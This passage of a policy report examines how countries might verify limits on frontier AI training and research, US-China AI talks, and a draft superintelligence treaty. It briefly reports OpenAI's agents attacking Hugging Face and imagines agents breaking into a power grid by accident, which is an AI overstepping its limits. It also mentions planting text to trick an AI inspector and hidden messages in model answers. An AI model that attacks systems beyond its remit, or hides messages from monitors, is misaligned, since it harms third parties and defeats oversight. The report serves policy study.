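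The method measures or restricts traffic without reading it, so it reveals little about the model. Inspectors can also examine cables by eye. The method would be less effective if researchers found ways to train with less communication. A technique that cut the traffic to a hundredth would shorten the 51 years to about six months. Scher suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on training across scattered computers for this reason. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use and doesn't need fast links between groups.

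### Hardware that reveals tampering

Meters, cameras and chips with secret keys sit in a building that the inspected country controls. Inspectors can put them in sealed cases that show signs of having been opened, as the IAEA does with its cameras, and return to examine the seals. That requires little new technology. It is much harder to build a meter or an AI chip that a state's best engineers can't secretly alter over several months.

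Some chips can already report securely on the code they are running. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing. IFP thinks chipmakers could vastly improve such features. Chipmakers might also build chips that work only with permission, and Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. But a country might reasonably fear that its rival had built a back door into a chip or could withdraw the licences in a crisis.

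Equipment outside the chips avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can add it to existing data centres and both sides can take samples apart. The fingerprinting proposal is designed to monitor a whole cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. IFP admits that involving the US government in developing such tools may reduce foreign confidence in them, but thinks speed matters more than including other countries from the start. That is risky for a tool meant for a treaty, because it can't check anything in China if China won't install it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, emphasises the need for research that both countries can trust.

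### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers may reveal a secret training project that no instrument can detect, because the project needs engineers and any of them might report it if they had a safe way to do so. Scher recommends anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for a whistleblower's family. He cites an American program for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum matters because a reward is of little use to someone whose own government is running the secret project.

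Governments also spy on one another, and arms-control treaties have openly allowed it. Starting with SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

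A country can use whistleblowers and spies to check compliance without new technology or the other side's consent, but nobody can calculate how much they miss. A government may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the person who supplied it, which makes it hard to convince other countries that a breach took place.

### Why research is harder to check

An agreement that limited training but not research would weaken over time, because better algorithms let people build more capable models with the same compute. In a June 2026 paper, Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that countries might use to verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. He deliberately leaves open what the ban would cover.

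| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, searches, sting operations | The projects may leave few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, records of research, AI systems that review code | Staff may work outside the monitored systems |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do | They don't cover hidden chips |
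| Spread of dangerous AI and knowledge | 3 | Protecting model weights and algorithms | They prevent breaches instead of detecting them |

Research needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which examined the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers could have produced about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. Under the draft treaty, a group could own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that size worldwide.

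Legal and illegal research can also look alike. Power readings may show whether chips are being used for training or inference, but not whether a small experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. An inspector would have to read the code and understand its purpose, and sometimes even the researchers won't know in advance which results will improve frontier models.

AI systems make the task harder still. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, so a government could in principle keep track of them. But an AI system that does research can be run in as many copies as the available chips allow, and it has no colleagues or conscience that might lead to a leak. Scher adds, however, that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

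Even so, small experiments are of limited use. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, and a secret group that finds a better algorithm still needs a large cluster to build a frontier model with it. If inspectors monitor the large clusters, they can look for undisclosed training methods. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms. It makes the results of secret research much less useful, though it doesn't reveal the research itself.

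He also favours AI systems that review an organisation's code and report only whether it appears to break the rules, like those proposed for company audits. IFP's version, the "AI inspector", would lose its memory after each inspection. But somebody has to check that the reviewer sees all the code, and the inspected side could plant text to trick the reviewer. IFP expects inspectors to face new evasion tactics constantly and have to keep countering them, and it wants to combine AI inspectors with other methods.

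A ban would deter many researchers without anyone having to catch them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how seriously governments enforce the law. He also warns that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Monitoring researchers' devices and conversations is far more intrusive than counting chips, and countries with weak legal protections for individuals might agree to it more readily.

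### What is ready

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies have not become working prototypes. Equipment is also a problem, since a single rack of current AI chips can cost more than $3 million.

IFP proposes competitions in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. The main weakness in the existing evidence is that many tools have worked only when nobody was trying to defeat them, and these competitions would address that. But even a good competition couldn't match the effort of a major intelligence service.

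Governments could still verify a crude agreement today. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than that it is running only approved models. Better tools would mainly let countries keep more of their computers on. IFP warns that without them, an agreement to "pace" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

The table gives a rough judgement of each method, assuming that the country under inspection may be trying to cheat.

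| Method | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and location checks | Sales and shipping records; software that estimates a chip's location | A shared registry; checks that do not depend on one country's supplier | Location hardware that a state cannot fool |
| Inspection and power monitoring | Counting chips; cameras and seals; confirming that a site is switched off | Secure meters suited to data centres | Recognising training that the owner has disguised |
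| Replaying training | Repeating segments on a cooperative company's own computers | Chip logs; a trusted place to repeat the work | Training records that nobody can forge |
| Proof of training data | Examining data that a company hands over | Private review of very large datasets | Showing that a company did not use certain data |
| Recomputing answers | Exact repetition under fixed conditions | Reliable checks across large, varied clusters | Removing hidden messages from permitted answers |
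| Network limits | Inspecting cables and measuring traffic | Tamper-evident devices that record or cap traffic | Limits that withstand training methods with little communication |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Seals and cameras | Enclosures that inspectors can add to existing equipment | Chips that both sides trust and neither can secretly alter |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Protected channels, rewards, interviews, satellites | Faster sharing and analysis of evidence | Reliable lie detection |
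| Checks on research | Resident auditors, record-keeping, signed statements by staff | Automatic code review across an organisation | AI inspectors that resist deception; telling permitted research from forbidden research |

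## Would an international agreement hold?

A country that can verify an agreement still has to persuade its rival to sign it. Inspectors then have to detect cheating early enough to matter, and the other parties need a response that makes cheating not worth the risk. Few proposals cover all of this. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, for example, does not cover what happens after someone detects a breach.

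### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments' accounts differ mainly in wording. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

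The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose, InfoCom reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first talks that month, and the next round is set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, expected that round to cover how to define a major risk, the rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

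Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, but no written statement from the meeting included their understanding on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its checks on chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So far, the two countries have talked about safety while competing as hard as before.

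The incident channel is the easiest part to sustain, because both sides gain from it and neither has to slow down. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would badly want to convince Beijing that it was not an attack. But a government has to know about an incident before it can report it, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that does this. OpenAI took nine days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so if the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might well have known before Washington did.

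### From guidelines to a halt

Stronger agreements ask each country to give up more and to check more.

| Agreement | What each country gives up | What the other must check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some embarrassing information | Very little | Agreed in September 2026, with details unsettled |
| Shared guidelines on testing and automated AI research | Little, if they are voluntary | Whether companies follow them | IFP's proposal for the US–China talks |
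| Limits on automated AI research | Some speed | How large data centres are used, and for what research | An idea without an agreed text |
| A halt to more capable general-purpose AI | Most capability gains, perhaps for decades | All large groups of chips, new chips and research | A draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

For the guidelines, IFP cites the commitments that companies, including American and Chinese developers, signed in Seoul in 2024. It also suggests that the American and Chinese governments start discussing which verification tools they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or use a third party.

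A limit on automated research would need a trigger. IFP's examples include capability rising faster than a set rate from one model to the next, an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and loss-of-control incidents causing a set amount of harm. The encryption trigger is the clearest, but a government whose companies had broken encryption would have a strong reason to keep it secret so that it could read its rival's messages. Harm from incidents is harder to conceal, but that trigger would apply only after the damage had happened.

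### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. The treaty would therefore have to cover nearly every country. The United States and China would begin as the only members of an executive council. They would encourage other countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or press them to join with sanctions.

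The cap of 10²⁴ operations on a training run is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many, so no one could legally repeat that run. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Koopmanschap and Barten list two looser proposals, each with an absolute limit of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

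The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and the draft requires no approval for training runs smaller than that. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would cut that time to two years or less. Progress can also come in jumps. In one study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for a sevenfold saving by itself.

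The treaty would take effect in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and tightening as political support grew. Scher and colleagues would end the restrictions once the danger had passed, and they suggest conditions such as several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They admit that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, many benefits of better AI would be lost, and governments could abuse their surveillance powers. They also see no political will for it yet.

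### Would governments sign?

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people have to watch it. According to Al Bayan, Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Supporters of a halt accept that this is a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is much weaker against a limit that also binds China, unless China could cheat unnoticed. However reliable the inspections, a country that expects to win still gives up more by agreeing to stop.

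Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls", the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP's figures show what those controls might achieve. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and a lead of about eight months. It puts the American and allied production advantage much higher, at 50 to 100 times, but China also gets computing power through permitted sales, smuggling, chips made for front companies and computers rented abroad. The White House says a leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, was trained on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

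IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold, but that would add only several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven months. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. With a longer lead, American companies could slow down more without being overtaken, which is the best argument for Amodei's approach.

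The controls are less useful in bargaining. If the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, they give China no reason to sign. Offering to relax some of them in return for inspections would give it one, but would shorten the lead the controls are meant to protect. Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent attributed a lack of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 to that effort. A larger Chinese chip industry would make future inspectors more reliant on access to factories inside China.

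This combination of talks and controls explains much of the Chinese objection. The Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" and exclude it from governing AI. The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei openly wants a wider American lead. It applies less well to the draft treaty, whose common cap would let China catch up to the limit and stop the United States from going beyond it. Beijing has not refused to negotiate. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for the United Nations to have a central role.

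Advocates of a halt think that pacing is too weak. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a policy of stopping when danger appears may stop one model too late. They add that governments would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains new ones, and that more chips would have spread around the world by then.

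Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of halting is about whether AI can help make its successors safe. If it can, slowing today's development might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that it can, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too untrustworthy. Amodei believes that careful developers can build AI safely. Neither side can prove its view of a technology that does not exist yet. An unnecessary halt would delay medical and economic progress by years, but a mistaken decision to continue might be irreversible.

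Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Current policy in both countries supports his view. The incident channel was possible because neither country had to settle these disputes to agree to it.

### Would anyone find cheating in time?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that the agreement's controls must cover anyone with enough chips to break it. The agreement can then fail in three ways.

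| Failure | Example | Last resort | Effect of needing less compute to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled acquisition | New chips disappear before they reach a monitored site | Stop making chips | Smaller losses matter, but tracking still works |
| Hidden capacity | A country never declares chips it already owns | None | Becomes unworkable first |
| Escape from control | A monitored data centre trains a forbidden model | Cut the site's power | Monitoring costs more, but still works |

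The last resorts explain why hidden capacity is the weakest point, since nobody can switch off a building they haven't found.

Unless the parties track every new chip, the stock of hidden chips can keep growing. With tracking, they only have to search once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Every year before an agreement adds more chips that they will later have to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million existing AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but the number gives a rough ceiling on how large a secret cluster could be.

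Falling compute requirements make it harder to find the sites that could produce a dangerous model. Researchers can already find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for that many chips. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 H100s now would need about 100 in just over four years. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres have enough power for 100 H100s, and so do millions of other commercial buildings. Governments would then have to monitor universities and small firms as well as a few large companies.

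How soon inspectors find a hidden site matters as much as whether they find it. At the rate used earlier for 16 chips, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's cap in about three days. They would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, where California's law begins to apply. A six-month search would therefore be too slow to enforce the cap, but might still stop an attempt to train a model as large as today's frontier models. With 100,000 H100s, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take only about a month.

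Intelligence agencies would do much of the searching. IFP expects that governments may want a deal before verification tools are ready, in which case these agencies would have to judge whether the other side was complying. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and political barriers, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Their ranking of the three failures is therefore more reliable than any conclusion that tracking or monitoring would succeed.

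### What would happen after a breach?

Enforcement under the draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and could extend to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project. That might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. Sanctions against the United States or China would be costly to both sides, and an attack on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. If one of them broke the treaty, the realistic penalty would be that the other stopped complying too.

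Whether that is enough depends partly on how fast the breach comes to light. Suppose two countries play the two-company game once a month. Each gets 50 a month while both are careful. A country that cheats gets 70 a month until its rival finds out, and from then on both race and get 30. Let δ be the weight each country gives to next month's result compared with this month's, and k the number of months that cheating stays hidden. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

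50 ≥ 70 − 40 × δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

A government gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for at least seven months when δ = 0.9, or at least four months when δ = 0.8. A government that expects the race to be decided soon gives later months little weight, so the same inspectors deter it less. If a few months of cheating could win the race outright, the threat to resume racing would not deter it at all.

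A fast breakout is possible because the draft leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues calculate that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI. That makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond when someone breaks it.

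### How a treaty should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how the reason for a treaty should determine the rules for leaving it. The paper assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute and will raise the cap in steps. If they want to wait until AI is safe, they should ideally raise the cap only when there is proof of safety, but they may not agree on what counts as proof. They can all agree that five years have passed, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe.

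Other conditions also have drawbacks:

- **Expert approval** could follow the science closely, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts and resent being bound by them.
- **A period without serious incidents** is easier to observe, but says little about more powerful models. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an incident deliberately.
- **A joint international AI project** might remove the race. But if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

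Finke surveys eight past agreements or groups of agreements, and none has a test for when its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit rules deal with a country that wants to leave early. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a country to withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States used that clause to leave in 2002.

Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre, because the clause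 is meant for cases where a country outside the treaty is about to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

A short notice period suits a treaty meant to protect its members from outsiders, but it is a poor fit for a treaty against superintelligence, because one departing member could endanger everyone else. The five-year term has a similar problem, because a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Companies could also prepare for that date. Keeping the cap until the parties agreed to lift it would remove the incentive to wait, but fewer governments would sign. As a compromise, the treaty could renew automatically for short periods unless several members, including the United States and China, voted to end it.

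### Nuclear inspections and the ban on biological weapons

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty improved partly because of earlier failures. Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that countries declared. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they visited regularly. In 1992 their samples from North Korea showed that it had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors more information, wider access to undeclared places, and the right to test the environment for traces of nuclear work. Each country has to accept it separately, and some have not.

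Better detection did not settle how to respond to North Korea. The country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed that decision, and left in 2003. Many governments never recognised the withdrawal, as Finke notes, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection body. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system,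 but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell weapons work from legitimate research and feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

Large groups of AI chips resemble nuclear material in that inspectors can count and track them. AI research is more like biological research, because a small team can do it, and harmless work may look the same as dangerous work. An agreement that monitored chips but relied on promises about research would therefore have strong verification for chips and weak verification for research.

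AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make an agreement harder to keep. Nuclear inspectors treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. A thief can copy a finished model without removing the original, and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. After inspections failed in Iraq, it took six years to agree on better rules, and several generations of frontier models could appear in that time.

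Countries may also tolerate less cheating on AI than on nuclear arms. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept some uncertainty about each other's arsenals because a few hidden warheads among thousands would not have decided a war. If one hidden project could produce superintelligence, verification would have to detect nearly every serious attempt. If AI improves gradually and its effects take years to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a small secret project would give a country less of an advantage, and an imperfect agreement could still be worthwhile.
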